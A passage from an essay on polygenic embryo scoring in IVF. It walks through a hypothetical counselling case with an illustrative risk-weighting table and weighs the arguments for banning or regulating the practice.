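Scores from several competing companies would protect families from one company's mistake, provided the companies don't all rely on the same data. An unintended benefit is that when two rankings disagree, a couple can't simply follow the algorithm. They have to think about why the rankings differ or accept that the embryos are too close to rank. However, they might keep buying scores until one favours the embryo they already liked.

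### One consultation, from questions to transfer

The following hypothetical case is set in the United States and goes against ASRM's advice. No clinic is known to follow all the steps in it. The couple have five embryos with normal chromosomes, more than most patients get, and a family history of type 2 diabetes and Alzheimer's disease.

1. A counsellor who works for neither the clinic nor the company meets the couple before anyone scores the embryos. She asks how much extra risk of diabetes they would accept to lower the risk of Alzheimer's disease by one percentage point. They settle on three points and write it down. They can still add or drop a disease, or decide against scoring.

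2. The company calculates the risks. The couple can't judge these figures themselves, but they can send the data to a second company, and the counsellor can look up whether anyone independent has tested the scores.

3. The software applies the weights. In the table, a lower total is better. The company's standard index counts a point of either disease equally, and the last column counts a point of Alzheimer's disease three times.

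| Embryo | Diabetes risk | Alzheimer's risk | Company's total | Couple's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | 12% | 34 | 58 |
| B | 30% | 7% | 37 | 51 |
| C | 27% | 10% | 37 | 57 |
| D | 35% | 9% | 44 | 62 |
| E | 25% | 11% | 36 | 58 |

4. The counsellor shows them that A would have come first under the standard index, and that B overtakes it once Alzheimer's disease counts more than 1.6 times as much as diabetes. She asks whether they really mean three. This is the point at which the couple have the most influence, because a change of mind from three to one and a half would put A narrowly ahead. They talk about his grandmother's last years and keep the three.

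5. An embryologist who hasn't seen the ranking grades the embryos by eye, records her choice, and then looks at the image-based scores. She thinks B is as likely to implant as A. Had she thought B's chances were poor, the couple could have decided to transfer A first and keep B for later.

6. The couple choose B. The doctor asks them to say in their own words what they chose and what they gave up. If they answer "it's the healthiest one", the doctor sends them back to the counsellor. Otherwise the clinic records the choice, the reason, and both versions of the ranking.

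7. The embryologist checks the label and thaws the embryo. The couple can still stop until the doctor transfers it. After that, nobody can change which embryo they chose.

8. If the transfer fails, the clinic asks the couple again and doesn't move automatically to C, which is next on the list. Their priorities may have changed, or a failed transfer may have made the chance of pregnancy matter more to them than a small difference in risk.

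The process adds perhaps two or three hours of conversation. The couple could still follow the standard index by telling the counsellor at the start that they have no strong views and are happy to count the diseases equally, but they would have to choose it knowingly.

### Prohibition or regulated use

Ishii thinks societies should consider prohibiting polygenic selection, at least for now. Much of his argument concerns what happens after birth. A child with a low predicted risk of diabetes still needs a good diet and exercise, and one with a high predicted IQ still needs teaching. Parents who trust a score too much may neglect these things, or they may try too hard to make the prediction come true. A teenager may then refuse to live by their rules. Ishii also cites research linking the genetics of higher IQ to a raised risk of Parkinson's disease, so widespread selection for intelligence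 might lead to more cases of the disease.

These harms are plausible, but nobody has observed them in selected children. Ishii doesn't treat the ban as permanent. Germany and Italy once prohibited all genetic testing of embryos and later allowed it for serious genetic disease, and he thinks some countries might eventually permit polygenic selection against serious late-onset diseases that have no good treatment. A temporary ban makes sense because it limits how many families use polygenic scores while researchers find out whether the scores work, and because a legislature can lift a ban more easily than it can close an industry with thousands of satisfied customers.

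The first argument against a ban is that it would certainly take the decision away from parents, to protect them from a system that might gradually do the same. The couple in the consultation understood their choice better than most patients understand any medical decision, yet a ban would treat them the same as a couple who followed an index blindly. Haining and colleagues also note that restricting a technology because only some people can afford it would leave some worse off and nobody better off.

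Scoring embryos adds little physical risk for couples who are having IVF and embryo testing anyway. For couples who start IVF only to get scores, the hormones, the egg collection and any harm to the embryo all result from the wish to select. A regulator could therefore allow scoring only for couples having IVF for other reasons, which would respect most of the choices people now make and remove the most worrying ones. Couples who wanted scores badly enough could still exaggerate their fertility problems.

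Fox (2016), in *Selective Procreation in Public and Private Law*, rejects both compelling and prohibiting selection. He would combine support for it, such as subsidies and malpractice claims, with restraints, such as special taxes, compulsory counselling, limits on advertising, and rules about how clinics present the options. The rules about presentation are the most relevant to the problem of delegation. For example, a clinic might have to list embryos in random order until the parents have stated their priorities. Fox accepts that this mixture would contradict itself, because he thinks people reasonably want both to control reproduction and to accept its limits.

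Waters and colleagues object to turning reproduction into a field for selection and enhancement at all, whoever does the selecting. Only a ban would meet their objection, since even the most careful consultation would leave selection in place.

Patients can also get around bans. The Pulitzer Center describes the United States as a destination for fertility patients from around the world, and the British couples who send data abroad don't have to travel. They have less protection than an American couple could have, because a company gives them a ranking that their clinic has legal reasons not to discuss. Britain could keep its ban on clinics selling or ordering polygenic scores and still let their counsellors explain scores that patients have obtained elsewhere. Some couples would probably see that as permission, though they would already have the scores.
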